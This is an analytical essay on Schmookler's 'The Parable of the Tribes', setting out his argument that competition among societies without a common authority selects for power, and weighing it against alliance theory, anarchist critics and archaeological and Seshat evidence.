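# The Parable of the Tribes: Schmookler's Argument That Anarchy Selects for Power

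## What is the parable of the tribes, and what was it meant to explain?

The parable of the tribes is a theory of social evolution, the long-run change in how societies live and organise themselves. The American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler set it out in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984). He argued that when many societies live within reach of one another and no higher authority governs them, a single aggressor is enough to push all of them toward power, whatever their members want. He thought this pressure explained much of what has gone wrong with civilization.

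Schmookler says the idea came to him in 1970. It grew into a 1,600-page doctoral dissertation, which he turned into a book with the help of a two-year grant from the Ford Foundation. The University of California Press published the book in 1984, and SUNY Press published a second edition in 1995 with an added afterword on world order. The first chapter presents the core argument, and the rest of the book applies it to warfare, psychology, ecology, class and trade.

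### The puzzle

Schmookler starts from what he calls the commonsense theory, which he thinks most people hold without stating it. According to this theory, people look for better ways to live, discover and invent more of them over time, and keep the ones that suit them. His example is cuisine. A people tries every plant and animal around it, remembers what tasted good and what was poisonous, and swaps ingredients with its neighbours, so its food keeps getting better. If the rest of culture develops the same way, history should show steady improvement.

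Schmookler doubts that civilization has greatly improved human life. The great monuments of the ancient world, he writes, were built by the labour of slaves whose ancestors had been free. Modern states built thermonuclear weapons and totalitarian systems of rule. Anthropologists, for their part, had begun to describe hunter-gatherers as people who worked fairly little, had no rulers and kept close ties with one another. Even if ten thousand years of change have left people better off on balance, he finds the gain absurdly small compared with the size of the change. He compares civilization to a Rube Goldberg machine, a cartoon contraption as big as a house that lights a cigarette.

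One reply is that people choose badly. Smokers keep smoking, and the first farmers to irrigate couldn't have known that irrigation would eventually salt the soil. Schmookler accepts that this is part of the explanation but doubts that it is enough, because people in most times and places seem to have managed what they could control sensibly. So he infers a hidden force, much as astronomers infer an unseen body from its pull on visible ones. He wants this force to work like Darwin's natural selection, in which a consistent criterion selects among varied forms.

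Readers who think civilization has served people well will see less need for a hidden force. (Schmookler concedes in a note that civilized people now live longer than hunter-gatherers did, though he stresses how recent the gain is.) But the mechanism he describes doesn't depend on the puzzle that led him to it, and could work just as well if most people were content.

### From farming to the struggle for power

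Schmookler dates civilization from the domestication of plants and animals, about ten thousand years ago. Until then, the food supply had kept nearly every human group small and mobile. With farming, a few people could feed many, and a society could keep adding members and territory with no natural limit on its size.

Human numbers, like those of other animals, tend to rise unless many die early, so a growing society eventually reaches land that another society holds. It can then stop at the border, in which case its extra people die, or commit aggression by expanding further. No authority forbids aggression, so Schmookler concludes that some societies will surely choose it. Even a few aggressors are enough to force their neighbours to compete for power too, including those that want nothing that belongs to anyone else.

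Schmookler defines power as "the capacity to achieve one's will against the will of another". Power in this sense is coercive, because using it on people narrows their choices, whereas persuading them does not. Anarchy, in his argument, is the absence of any authority able to restrain the members of a system, not disorder within each member. Several well-run kingdoms with no authority above them therefore live in anarchy toward each other, and the freedom each enjoys endangers the rest.

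Much of Schmookler's argument comes from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who said that people with no common ruler live in a war of all against all, which he called the state of nature. Schmookler accepts the description but rejects the name, because he says wild animals do not live like that and, to a great extent, neither did foraging bands. He argues that people stumbled into this war when they began to farm.

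### The parable and its four outcomes

In Schmookler's parable, a group of tribes live within reach of one another. If all of them choose peace, they all have peace. But if all but one choose peace, and that one is strong and wants conquest, four things can happen to its neighbours.

The first is destruction, in which the aggressor defeats a tribe, kills its people and takes the land. The second is absorption and transformation, in which the aggressor spares the defeated but remakes their society to serve its own ends. The third is withdrawal, in which a tribe escapes to a remote place that nobody else wants and its old home becomes part of the aggressor's empire. The last is imitation. A tribe that stays and defends itself has to match the aggressor's strength, so if that strength came from a new weapon or a new way of organising people, the defenders must adopt something similar.

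In the first three cases, the aggressor's way of life spreads to more territory. In the fourth, it spreads even if the aggressor gains no territory, because the defenders have adopted it. Schmookler's lesson is that "no one is free to choose peace", because peace requires every tribe's agreement, while any single tribe can force all the others to seek power. He compares power to a disease that, once it enters such a system, gradually spreads to every part of it.

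In three of these outcomes, a weak society simply loses to a strong one. The argument depends mainly on the fourth, imitation. If a tribe could hold its valley without becoming like its attacker, that would be a fifth outcome, and the ways of power would stop spreading there.

### Why selection matters more than struggle

Schmookler calls the struggle for power the smaller step in his argument. In that struggle, societies arm, threaten and fight. The larger step is the selection for power. As societies struggle, the ways of life that give them competitive strength spread and the others disappear, whatever people prefer.

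Power decides which kinds of society last only when societies both differ widely and compete. If a hundred foraging bands fought constantly but lived in much the same way, winners would replace losers and life in the region would hardly change, because their customs were nearly the same. If a hundred very different farming societies never met, none could displace another. Schmookler describes the two conditions as the jaws of a trap, and he thinks farming closed both, since it made new kinds of society possible and brought them into conflict.

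Selection for power can shape almost any part of a culture, because almost any part can add to a society's strength. Schmookler lists political and economic organisation, technology, ideology and even people's psychology. Iron-makers prevail over peoples who have only copper, riders over people on foot, and tightly led societies over those that leave more to local custom. Peoples who revere nature give way to peoples willing to exploit it. No society can safely stop at any level of power, because invention has no end point. Schmookler remarks that Rome's might couldn't survive today even in one of the world's weaker regions. Societies may first have fought because they needed land to feed themselves, but over time selection favours those that want more power than they need.

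This selection can be slow and hard to see, and weaker ways of life can last beside stronger ones for centuries. It also doesn't require anyone to put power first. Schmookler compares it to the selection of moths in industrial Britain. When coal dust blackened their surroundings, predators could easily spot the pale ones, and the species darkened over generations. Darkness did not become the purpose of a moth's life, and it didn't affect how moths flew, what they ate or how they bred. Selection for power could likewise have set the direction of civilization while most people were busy with farming, worship and raising children. Schmookler contrasts this with Marx, who held that economic life determines a society's politics and ideas. In the parable, no part of social life has to be more fundamental than the others, because selection acts on societies from outside.

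The analogy fits three of the outcomes better than the fourth, imitation, because a threatened society can decide to arm, whereas a pale moth cannot decide to darken. Schmookler writes that moths with human intelligence would have looked for ways to darken themselves, and he points to the nuclear arms race as a case of people doing the equivalent. Foresight therefore speeds up the process. It also makes imitation a choice, though one made under threat, so imitation depends on what people believe about their neighbours, which has no parallel in the moth story.

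### How much he claims

Schmookler argues that selection for power is an extremely important force in the evolution of civilization, but not the only one. This is milder than some sentences in the chapter, such as "Power therefore rules human destiny". Antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty can spread because people want them. Single events remain open, and a wise leader or a burst of invention can change the history of a continent. But he calls the overall direction, toward societies with more power, inevitable.

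Schmookler also admits that the long rise in societies' power proves little by itself. Many changes that made societies stronger also helped them do other things their members wanted, so power would have risen even if people had been choosing freely all along. The free-choice theory and the parable both predict that inventions will spread and that societies will grow more alike. The theories differ on whether people adopted the new ways because they liked them or because they had to, which historians must judge case by case.

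Schmookler does not blame human nature. His argument needs a creature inventive enough to escape its natural limits and capable of aggression, as almost any animal is under the right conditions, but not necessarily inclined to it. He supposes that any such species on another planet would meet the same fate, unless the terrain kept its societies apart. He wants readers to stop feeling guilty on behalf of the species and to look instead at the arrangement among societies, because it can change. He hopes for some form of world order.

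Schmookler argues that selection for power is indifferent to people's well-being, not hostile to it. A society that starves its members or cannot keep order will usually be weak, so the pressure for power prevents many miseries. But then people eat well because feeding them makes their society stronger. Schmookler asks his affluent readers whether they resemble a squire living off his own land or a dairy cow. The farmer keeps the cow warm, safe and well fed for her milk, and slaughters her once she is worth more as meat. Her comfort is real, but it is no evidence that it will continue. Modern life can therefore be pleasant without contradicting the theory. If wealth and freedom currently make nations strong, the theory predicts wealthy and free nations for as long as that holds.

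### Rulers and markets

Chapter 7 applies the same reasoning within societies, where people also compete for power and the winners are seldom those the rest would have picked. A claimant to the Mughal throne might have to kill his brothers to get it, and Stalin eliminated every possible rival. Schmookler says that power corrupts, and that the most corrupt people often win it. Calling this anarchy stretches the word, since a state has an authority over its members. He responds that this authority is often just the winner of an earlier fight, with nobody above it. He cites John Locke's retort to Hobbes that a man who flees polecats and foxes is no safer within reach of a lion.

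Schmookler also extends the parable to markets, calling the case for the free market its reverse image. In both, actors who look after themselves produce a result that none of them intended, but Adam Smith's followers expect that result to be good. Schmookler thinks competitive markets do produce wealth efficiently and protect workers better than Marx allowed. But he objects that they give weight to money rather than people, fail to account for harm to bystanders, and undervalue nature and the future.

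Schmookler's best example is an Iowa farmer who worries about the soil that washes away as he grows corn. If he raises his price to cover the loss, buyers go elsewhere. If he switches to methods that protect the soil but cost more, his neighbours undersell him. If he persists, he may go bankrupt, and his land may pass to someone with fewer scruples. This can happen even if every farmer in the state would like to save the soil, because none of them can act on that wish without a decision that binds them all.

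Nobody conquers the Iowa farmer, and his neighbours need not wish him harm. Schmookler's original definition of power, one will prevailing over another, barely applies here, and he loosens it in this chapter to include the power of money, which works by offering people options. Among both tribes and farms, though, competition removes those who bear a burden their rivals avoid. This idea is more general than the parable and doesn't require an aggressor.

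### Does the argument need a harmonious nature?

Schmookler contrasts this with a picture of life before civilization that many biologists would dispute. Natural selection, he writes, shapes "entire ecological communities" as well as species, and favours combinations of creatures that maintain the flows of food and energy they all depend on. In his account, each creature has its place in an order that needs no ruler. Human beings broke out of that order, and the selection for power emerged as a new evolutionary principle.

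In an essay for Prosocial World (2024), the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson recounts that many biologists after Darwin assumed that groups, species and whole ecosystems are organised for their own good. This view lost its standing after George C. Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) made it widely understood that such adaptations evolve only under special conditions. Selection favours traits that help an organism do better than its neighbours, and these traits are often bad for the group or the ecosystem. For example, a tree that outgrows the others takes their light, so they grow taller too, and the whole forest puts more wood into trunks to catch the same sunlight.

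Group selection is still debated. Sober and Wilson, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, call Williams's book a landmark but reject its critique of group selection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) describes considerable debate over which entities selection acts on. But even Wilson, who supports group selection, treats good design in ecosystems as requiring special conditions. Schmookler, writing eighteen years after Williams, assumed such design was the general rule.

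The parable doesn't depend on the assumption that wolves and sheep form a harmonious whole. It requires societies within reach of one another, differences among them that affect their strength, no authority over them, and at least one that sets out to conquer. If Williams was right, the tribes are in much the same position as the trees, and the mechanism looks more plausible because it has a precedent in nature. But this would weaken Schmookler's larger story, in which a harmonious order came before civilization and a second one might follow it. Without the first order, selection for power is an old natural process that now acts on societies, and nature offers much less of a model for how to end it.

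## Must peaceful societies become like the aggressor, and would a common government prevent it?

Schmookler presents the parable as a story. Written out as an argument, it has seven premises:

1. Several societies live within reach of one another.
2. No authority above them can restrain any of them.
3. Sooner or later, at least one sets out to conquer its neighbours.
4. Conquest pays, so each victory makes the next one easier.
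5. A threatened society gets no help from outside.
6. It can defend itself only by becoming more like its attacker.
7. If it cannot defend itself, it loses its people, its independence or its land.

The conclusion is that the ways of power spread through the whole system, whatever most of its members want.

Few readers will dispute that societies have lived side by side without a common ruler, or that some have been aggressive. The argument depends mostly on the claims that conquest benefits the conqueror, that no one helps the society under attack, and that a society must become like its attacker to defend itself. Schmookler supports the last claim by saying that "power can be stopped only by power". This doesn't fully support it, because a mountain range or a large group of friendly neighbours can stop an army without being much like it.

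### Ten tribes: an illustration

In an invented example that shows how much each claim matters, ten tribes each start with power 10 and welfare 10. One militarizes, which raises its power to 12 and cuts its welfare to 7. An attack succeeds if the attacker's power exceeds the defender's, and each conquest adds 5 to the attacker's power.

| Attacker's power | Defender | Does the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|
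| 12 | One unchanged tribe (10) | Yes |
| 12 | One tribe that copied at once (12) | No |
| 17, after one conquest | One tribe that copied (12) | Yes |
| 17, after one conquest | Two unchanged tribes in alliance (20) | No |
| 22, after two conquests | Two unchanged tribes in alliance (20) | Yes |
| 12, where attackers need more than 1.5 times the defender's power | One unchanged tribe (10) | No |

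If every tribe stands alone and none changes, the aggressor conquers all nine others and finishes with power 57. If all nine copy it at once, no tribe is conquered, but every tribe now has welfare 7, so total welfare has dropped from 100 to 70. No tribe is safer than it was before the first one armed. The ways of power have spread everywhere without a battle, as Schmookler predicts. Copying the aggressor after its first conquest is too late, because it raises a tribe's power only to 12, which is less than the aggressor has by then.

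These results depend on what the aggressor gains from winning. If holding down a beaten tribe uses up everything that tribe yields, the aggressor stays at 12. It can still conquer tribes that do nothing, but any tribe that copies it, however late, is safe. If the aggressor loses 3 with each conquest, it falls to 9 after the first and cannot beat anyone else.

### Allies

Schmookler's four outcomes describe what can happen to a tribe on its own. Peaceful tribes that form an alliance can survive without militarizing, even if they wait until the aggressor has conquered five tribes. At that point the aggressor has a strength of 37, while the four tribes still free have a combined strength of 40 if they all fight. After a sixth conquest, the aggressor has 42 and the remaining three tribes have 30, so it is too late for an alliance to stop it.

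Allies are hard to gather because each tribe would rather let the others fight, and the tribes furthest from the aggressor have the least reason to hurry. An alliance that solves this problem may still come to resemble the aggressor, though more slowly. This seems to have happened along the Rhine and upper Danube. Schmookler mentions in a note that peoples there, after a long confrontation with Rome, formed the larger federations of the Franks and Alamanni, which could put far more men into the field.

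The political scientist Alexander Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, asks what makes allies reliable. He starts from an argument almost identical to the parable: "One predator will best a hundred pacifists." He thinks the argument is powerful because it assumes only one power-seeker, not a world full of them. He does not cite Schmookler in this passage, so the likeness is not evidence that he borrowed the argument.

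Wendt then argues that the effect of a predator depends on how far the other states already identify with one another. With only two states, the victim must look after itself or suffer the consequences. With many, the outcome depends on their history. States that have learned to fear betrayal will hesitate to join forces, and will probably fall out once the danger has passed. But states that each regard the others' security as their own responsibility will defend a victim even if the predator poses no threat to them. Applied to the ten tribes, this means that the same numbers can produce opposite results. The aggressor's 12 face a combined 90 if the other nine tribes trust one another, but if those tribes are strangers, the aggressor defeats them one at a time.

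Wendt allows that a predator strong enough to beat the whole group will bring power politics back. He also accepts that once mutual distrust is established among states, the system rewards competition and punishes altruism, which makes that distrust hard to escape. So it matters a great deal whether the predator appears before or after trust has formed.

Wendt also considers whether the predator might change, which none of the four outcomes covers. If a state is aggressive because others have victimized it, reassurance may help. His example of a state trying to break such a pattern is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. To remove the West's grounds for distrust, Gorbachev withdrew from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe and cut Soviet forces by more than he asked of the West. Wendt adds that such gestures leave the state that makes them vulnerable unless the other side responds.

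An alliance of this kind doesn't escape the selection for power. It wins because it is stronger, and groups whose members defend one another will outlast those that are less loyal. Loyalty among neighbours becomes a form of power that partly replaces soldiers. Wendt comes closer to describing a real escape when he asks why the United States does not conquer the Bahamas. It could easily do so, so he attributes its restraint to the norm that states respect one another's sovereignty. Where that norm holds, a weak state can survive without arming. But this depends on strong states continuing to observe the norm, and Schmookler worries that one of them will stop.

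### Strong positions and refusal to obey

Defenders often have walls, know the ground and fight close to their own food. If attackers therefore need more than 1.5 times the defender's power, the militarized tribe, with a power of 12, can't conquer an unchanged neighbour with a power of 10, because it would need more than 15. The first attack fails, so nobody has to change, and the aggressor doesn't gain the strength that conquest would have brought.

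Schmookler could answer that invention has no end point, so some tribe will eventually reach 16. Its neighbours would then need only 11 to hold out. Defensive advantage therefore weakens the selection for power but doesn't end it, since a society only has to stay within some distance of the strongest. It also favours different strengths. A militia that knows its own hills may do more for a tribe's survival than an army built for conquest, and may disrupt the rest of the tribe's life much less.

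Nonviolent resistance challenges a different premise, that conquest benefits the conqueror. The American theologian Walter Wink is a well-known advocate. According to its publisher, Fortress Press (2017), his book *Engaging the Powers* asks how people can oppose evil without "being made evil ourselves", which is very nearly the question the parable raises. In *Jesus’ Third Way*, Wink (1998) grants that Jesus' teaching on nonviolence would be "impractical, masochistic, and even suicidal" if it meant passivity. He rejects that reading and looks for a form of resistance that is neither violent nor submissive.

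If a conquered tribe refuses to work, pay taxes or follow orders, and the aggressor gains nothing from it, conquest adds 0 instead of 5 and the aggressor stays at 12. Schmookler accepts part of this reasoning in his second chapter. He writes that a ruler who relies on force alone needs more of it to hold the same territory, which is why the Romans found tolerance useful and why Hitler provoked resistance all over Europe. He also notes that the Jews kept a distinct culture for two thousand years without a homeland, so a people can lose its land and still keep its way of life.

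However, refusal gives people leverage only over a conqueror who needs them. Schmookler points out that invaders who want the land but have no use for its inhabitants may kill them, and that this is most likely where the gap in power is widest. He adds that terror can subdue even people who might have been strong. Nonviolent resistance is therefore a fifth outcome for only some societies, and many of the weakest are not among them.

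Schmookler could reply that allies, walls and strikes are all forms of power, so a tribe that uses them has still adopted the ways of power. That is correct by his definition, because each of them lets the tribe get its way against the aggressor's will. But if every successful defence counts as imitation, the four outcomes are exhaustive only by definition, and it no longer follows that defenders must live like their attackers. The argument then supports only a weaker claim, that societies with no means of resisting conquest tend to disappear. This is plausible, but it allows for survivors that are peaceful and well off.

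### The debate with the anarchists

Steven A. Peterson reviewed Schmookler's book for political scientists in March 1985. A much longer argument began that September in the journal of Earth First!, a radical environmental movement. In *Debate in the Earth First! Journal about ‘The Parable of the Tribes’*, Davis, Schmookler and Manes (1985) disagreed for two years about whether government solved the problem or caused it.

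John Davis, an editor of the journal, reviewed the book under the name Australopithecus. He called it one of the most important of the decade but complained that Schmookler explained "how we entered our plight, but not how we can escape it". Schmookler answered that he had heard this criticism more than any other, and that it distressed him. He thought people clearly had to build an order that would limit what societies do to one another and to nature, even if it wasn't clear how. Davis was mostly satisfied, but asked about the anarchist Murray Bookchin, who wanted stateless communities living in balance with their surroundings.

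Schmookler and the anarchists partly misunderstood each other because anarchists use the word anarchy for a society without rulers, which is not what Schmookler means by it. He objected that the anarchists could not explain where the state came from. If the state is the source of evil, and is itself evil, something must have produced it. He said that human beings had once lived in small self-governing groups and that states arose from them anyway. He asked what would stop this from happening again once a single outlaw community appeared.

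In response to this challenge, Christoph Manes, a scholar of Norse literature, conceded that Schmookler "seems to be right" that when one community centralizes its power, the others must follow, perish or flee. But he saw a difference in kind between revenge killings in Iron Age Sweden and a nuclear arms race, because only a state can turn people and land into war material on a large scale. He imagined that communities that remembered what states had done would recognize the first steps toward a new one and stop it with their neighbours' help. They would not copy the enemy, because that would mean losing what they were defending.

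Manes proposes an alliance in which shared memory supplies the trust that Wendt thinks alliances need. His main precedent is medieval Iceland, which he says held off feudal Europe for five centuries without a king or a standing army. But Iceland was surrounded by hundreds of miles of sea, so its independence may have owed more to defensive advantage than to resolve.

Schmookler replied that voluntary help is unreliable. He quoted Machiavelli's warning that distant powers ignore a neighbour's war until it reaches them, and noted that League of Nations members had failed to stop Mussolini's invasion of Abyssinia despite their promises. He also argued that states had arisen more or less independently about half a dozen times, so their rise was not a single accident that better-informed people could avoid.

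Manes then argued in 1987 that even if a government could protect people from one another, it could not protect the earth, because any central power needs roads, communications, weapons and factories, and gets them by exploiting nature. He wanted to undo technological culture as a whole, not regulate it. Schmookler answered that herders with no strong state over them had turned grassland into desert, and that Germanic tribes had felled Europe's forests long before Rome arrived. He asked what would restrain US Steel or Genghis Khan if no state could.

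Schmookler's argument about the origin of the state is stronger than Manes's. Manes needs a reason to expect a different result next time, but he offers only a wisdom that he admits nobody can guarantee. Schmookler's argument doesn't answer Manes's complaint about technology, however, because a government can be a product of competition and still do harm of its own. Schmookler's reply to that complaint rested largely on hope. He thought electronics might let technology develop without intruding ever more on nature, and he wagered that environmental decline in North America would stop within the lifetime of a baby born that year.

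### The order Schmookler wanted

Several of the anarchists assumed that Schmookler wanted an all-powerful world government. He said he sided with Locke, not Hobbes. He thought people should give up only the liberties they must to prevent destruction, and should build every possible safeguard against their own protectors. He was happy for civilization to break up into smaller communities, provided that some wider order restrained would-be conquerors and stopped any community from polluting the earth for the rest. He wanted power to stay dispersed as far as justice allowed, with checks and balances on whatever central power remained.

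At the global level, Schmookler came closer to Manes's position than the parable might suggest. Because a single world tyranny would be inescapable, he thought the best solution might be collective security, in which all states promise to defend any victim, together with a small international peacekeeping force. This could work only if even the strongest state had little military power compared with the other states acting together. He considered collective security a poor choice among small communities, where he preferred a limited central power.

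The afterword to the 1995 edition discusses two attempts at something similar. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States asked the United Nations Security Council for authorization before using force, and a broad coalition drove Iraq out. Schmookler knew that oil was a large part of the reason, but he thought the case could set a useful precedent because Iraq was strong enough for its defeat to matter and weak enough that others would dare oppose it. By contrast, he saw no prospect of the world forcing China out of Tibet. Then Yugoslavia broke up, and for two years outside powers did little while Serbian forces attacked Croatia and Bosnia. He concluded that the old calculation of national interest had governed both responses.

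The afterword adds practical proposals to the general argument. Schmookler wanted an international force of half a million soldiers, and a Security Council in which two permanent members, instead of one, would be needed to block a decision. He also argued that bombing the aggressors in Bosnia would have been worthwhile even if it could not win the war, because it would have made aggression less attractive to the next country tempted to try it. Bombing for this purpose would counter the premise that conquest benefits the conqueror, and would require less from other countries than winning the war.

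He also says that in a proper world order, Kuwaitis or Bosnians could be weaker than their neighbours "without being any the less secure". This is a good test for all the responses to the parable. Alliances, strong positions and refusal to obey don't pass it, because each protects a society by giving it another way to be strong.

### Would a world government end the struggle?

A world government would end anarchy between societies, so they would no longer need to arm against each other. If only one sovereign society remained, selection among sovereign societies would also stop. But people would then compete to control that government, and Schmookler's account of rulers such as Stalin gives little reason to expect the kindest to win. In his replies to the anarchists, he widened his definition of anarchy to cover any system that cannot prevent unjust violence by one part against another, and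 accepted that Nazi Germany was anarchic in this sense. By that definition, a world tyranny would not end anarchy.

A world state could even be worse than an ordinary tyranny. A badly run state may lose to a better-run rival, but a world state would have no rivals to defeat it if it governed badly.

This is why dispersing power matters so much to his proposal. Suppose the ten tribes keep their power of 10 each and also set up a common force with a power of 15. The force can defeat a tribe that militarizes to 12. If its commanders try to rule everyone, the tribes have a combined power of 100 and can stop them, but only if they act together, the same difficulty that alliances face. The tribes also need to set up the force early, because an aggressor that has reached 17 can beat it. States with large nuclear arsenals passed that point long ago, so such an order could begin only with their consent.

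## Does history show societies being selected for power?

In the second and third chapters of his book, Schmookler turns to history, where he sees two great waves of change. In the first, farming societies replaced hunter-gatherers over most of the earth. In the second, which was still under way when he wrote, industrial societies conquered agrarian ones or pushed them to modernise. Both waves made societies far more powerful, and each new kind of society spread until little remained of the old.

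Schmookler admits that the record of the first wave is unclear because the wave began so long ago, so he argues from recent encounters, in which more powerful peoples destroyed the foraging societies in their path. The anthropologist Stanley Diamond called these foragers "conscripts to civilization, not volunteers". The second wave is better documented but no easier to interpret, since many countries were plainly eager to industrialise. He replies that former colonies had learned what happens to the weak, and that Japan industrialised after watching European powers carve up the rest of Asia. But people also wanted less disease and drudgery, and he concludes that the relative weight of power and choice "must remain open".

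He also describes three long trends. Societies have grown larger. The sociologist Gerhard Lenski's figures, drawn mostly from recent societies, give a median size of 40 people for hunter-gatherer societies, 95 for simple gardening societies, 5,800 for more advanced ones and over 100,000 for agrarian states. They usually grew by conquest, because neighbours already held the land. Societies have also become more complex, with more specialised work and institutions, and their central governments have gained more control. After Prussia defeated France in 1870, the other continental powers copied Prussian conscription, and by 1888 Europe's peacetime armies totalled about three million men, as many as at the height of the Napoleonic Wars.

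These trends fit the parable, but Schmookler admits that power could also have risen as a by-product of changes people wanted for other reasons, such as the higher output that comes from specialised work.

A better test would be a change that made societies stronger and their members worse off, because free choice can't easily explain that. Farming may be such a change. Schmookler cites the anthropologist Mark Cohen, who argued that early farmers had a poorer diet than foragers, and that farming's only advantage was that it fed more people from the same land. But Cohen thought people began to farm because their numbers had outgrown the wild food supply, a reason unrelated to conquest. Schmookler accepts this explanation, so selection for power can at most explain why farming spread.

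### Where conquest changed little

Conquest often left people living much as before. When the Spanish overthrew the Incas, they replaced the national government, but much of village life continued and the villagers paid tribute to new masters. Schmookler explains that a conqueror has reason to remake a society only if it knows a much more productive way to run it, so conquest transforms societies most when the gap in power is widest. The British knew a much more productive way to run Ceylon, and within a century they turned forested hills into estates worked by labourers from India. Rome changed France and Spain more deeply than the Middle East, whose peoples were already about as well organised as the Romans.

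The Mongols are harder for Schmookler's argument to explain. Nomads repeatedly conquered China, which looks like a victory for the less developed society, and then adopted Chinese ways of governing. Schmookler answers that the nomads were as advanced as anyone in warfare, and that they won when China was weak and divided. He adds that the ultimate victory lies in controlling the peace, and the Mongols knew no way to run a vast farming society except the Chinese way.

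Both answers are reasonable, but they rely on different measures of power. The Mongols count as powerful because they won battles, and Chinese culture counts as powerful because it outlasted them. If a historian can choose the measure after seeing which way of life survived, no outcome can count against the theory.

Central control raises the same problem, because Schmookler thinks it weakens societies as well as strengthening them. Planners at the centre don't know enough. One Soviet mathematician predicted that economic planning would need the whole Russian population by 1980. People who work under orders lack motivation, and the incentives meant to replace it can reward the wrong thing. A Soviet factory whose quota was set in tons built tractors too heavy to use. Central control can also cause stagnation. The Chinese court restricted knowledge of firearms partly because it feared bandits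 at home, while no ruler in divided Europe could stop such knowledge from spreading.

Schmookler judged in 1984 that central control gave the Soviet Union an advantage in any sudden war, because the Soviets turned their steel into tanks while the West made cars and televisions. The Soviet Union broke up seven years later without fighting the West. He had conceded that resentment might destroy its empire in the long run, so the breakup doesn't refute him. But a theory about power is hard to test without a way to tell beforehand which society has more of it.

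### How farming spread through Europe

Schmookler could only argue about how farming spread, but ancient DNA now provides part of the answer. A region's first farmers should have foreign ancestry if they moved in and replaced or absorbed the local foragers, but should descend from those foragers if the foragers took up farming themselves.

In most of Europe, farming spread because farmers moved. In *Massive migration from the steppe was a source for Indo-European languages in Europe*, Haak, Lazaridis and colleagues (2015) analysed DNA from 69 people who lived between 8,000 and 3,000 years ago. The early farmers of Germany, Hungary and Spain were closely related to one another and clearly different from the local foragers. In *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain*, Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) compared 6 foragers with 67 early farmers. They concluded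 that farmers from the continent brought agriculture to Britain, and that British foragers contributed little ancestry to the later population.

Elsewhere the foragers left more descendants. In *Parallel palaeogenomic transects reveal complex genetic history of early European farmers*, Lipson, Szécsényi-Nagy and colleagues (2017) studied 180 people from Hungary, Germany and Spain and found that farmers mixed with local foragers over many centuries, to different degrees in different places. Jones, Zarina and colleagues (2017) examined six genomes from the Baltic region and two from Ukraine in *The Neolithic Transition in the Baltic Was Not Driven by Admixture with Early European Farmers*. They found that forager ancestry persisted in the Baltic, and that new ways of life arrived there without the influx of farmers that had transformed central Europe.

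So over much of Europe, farming did not spread mainly because foragers chose to adopt it, which counts against the commonsense theory. But the DNA doesn't show that the farmers conquered anyone. Land feeds more farmers than foragers, so a farming population can grow faster and fill a region without fighting. This would be selection among ways of life, but not necessarily for power in Schmookler's coercive sense. The DNA also can't show whether a forager who joined a farming village came as a captive or a willing spouse.

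Haak and colleagues found a second large migration. Roughly three-quarters of the ancestry of Corded Ware people in Germany about 4,500 years ago came from herders of the steppe north of the Black Sea. As with the Mongols, herders had gained ground against settled farmers, so the way of life that fed the most people did not always prevail.

### What the Seshat studies found

In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) studied what drives the evolution of military technology. They used Seshat, a databank that codes facts about past societies so that researchers can compare them statistically. Their sample was 373 societies that had occupied 35 areas around the world, each roughly 100 kilometres across, over almost 10,000 years before industrialisation. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each society used, including metals, projectiles, armour and fortifications,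 and combined them into one score. They then tested which conditions in one century predicted the score in the next.

| Condition a century earlier | Standardised effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The area's own score | 1.043 |
| Spread of iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Scores of societies with related languages | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia | 0.027 |
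| Farm productivity | 0.020 |

The first effect is large because societies usually keep the weapons they have, though it weakens at high scores. The other effects are small by comparison, but they add up over many centuries. When Turchin and colleagues left out each area's past and its ties to related societies, the remaining four conditions still accounted for 72 percent of the variation.

Surprisingly, a society's own population, territory and administration had no detectable effect on its later weapons. Its surroundings mattered much more. Turchin and colleagues suggest that once iron and cavalry gave some societies an advantage, others had to adopt them or develop defences. Distant areas also came to use the same sets of weapons, first in central Eurasia between 3000 and 2500 BCE and later much more widely. The parable predicts this pattern. Because weapons have few uses apart from coercion,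 power is harder to dismiss as a by-product here.

However, the Silk Routes carried goods and ideas as well as armies, and Turchin and colleagues had no direct measure of how much war a society faced. A society near the routes might have adopted new weapons out of fear, or simply because it heard about them sooner. The analysis also doesn't separate societies that adopted a weapon (imitation, in the parable's terms) from those conquered by people who already had it (absorption).

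The next year, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing Schmookler's third chapter by studying why societies became larger and more complex. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, published in Science Advances, they tested 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. Some causes came from theories that states grew because they provided useful services, and others from theories that emphasize class struggle or war. The best model combined rising farm productivity with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE.

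This favours Schmookler's view over the view that states grew mainly by serving their people, although farm productivity could have mattered without any war. Both studies link earlier conditions to later changes, which is better evidence of cause than correlation alone. But an unmeasured factor could still have caused both the conditions and the changes, and Turchin and colleagues call their causal reading provisional. The data also don't record what people wanted, and cavalry would predict empire just as well if most subjects had welcomed the empire for keeping the peace.

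### War without empires, and neighbours without war

New Guinea is an awkward case for the parable, because its many small societies fought one another constantly without producing ever larger powers. When a reader raised this warfare in an online exchange, Schmookler (2017) replied in *Better Human Story # 5-- The Parable of the Tribes* that these societies count as civilized in his sense because they grow food. He thought they could probably expand if they weren't hemmed in by one another on an island, and suggested that they offer a snapshot of how the struggle for power began.

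This explains the fighting, but it makes the lack of a conqueror more puzzling. Schmookler draws on the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who argued that the first states arose precisely where farmland was hemmed in, as in the valleys of coastal Peru, because villages there could expand only by taking over their neighbours. People have also farmed in the New Guinea highlands for about seven thousand years, which is a long time for selection for power to remain at an early stage.

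Schmookler's book contains the start of a better answer. He supposes that gardening peoples in New Guinea and the Amazon may fight mainly out of revenge, and that wars for land come with larger-scale farming. Root crops are also harder to store and tax than grain, so a victor may gain little from ruling the defeated. The parable's premise that conquest benefits the victor would then be false, and societies could fight for thousands of years and stay small.

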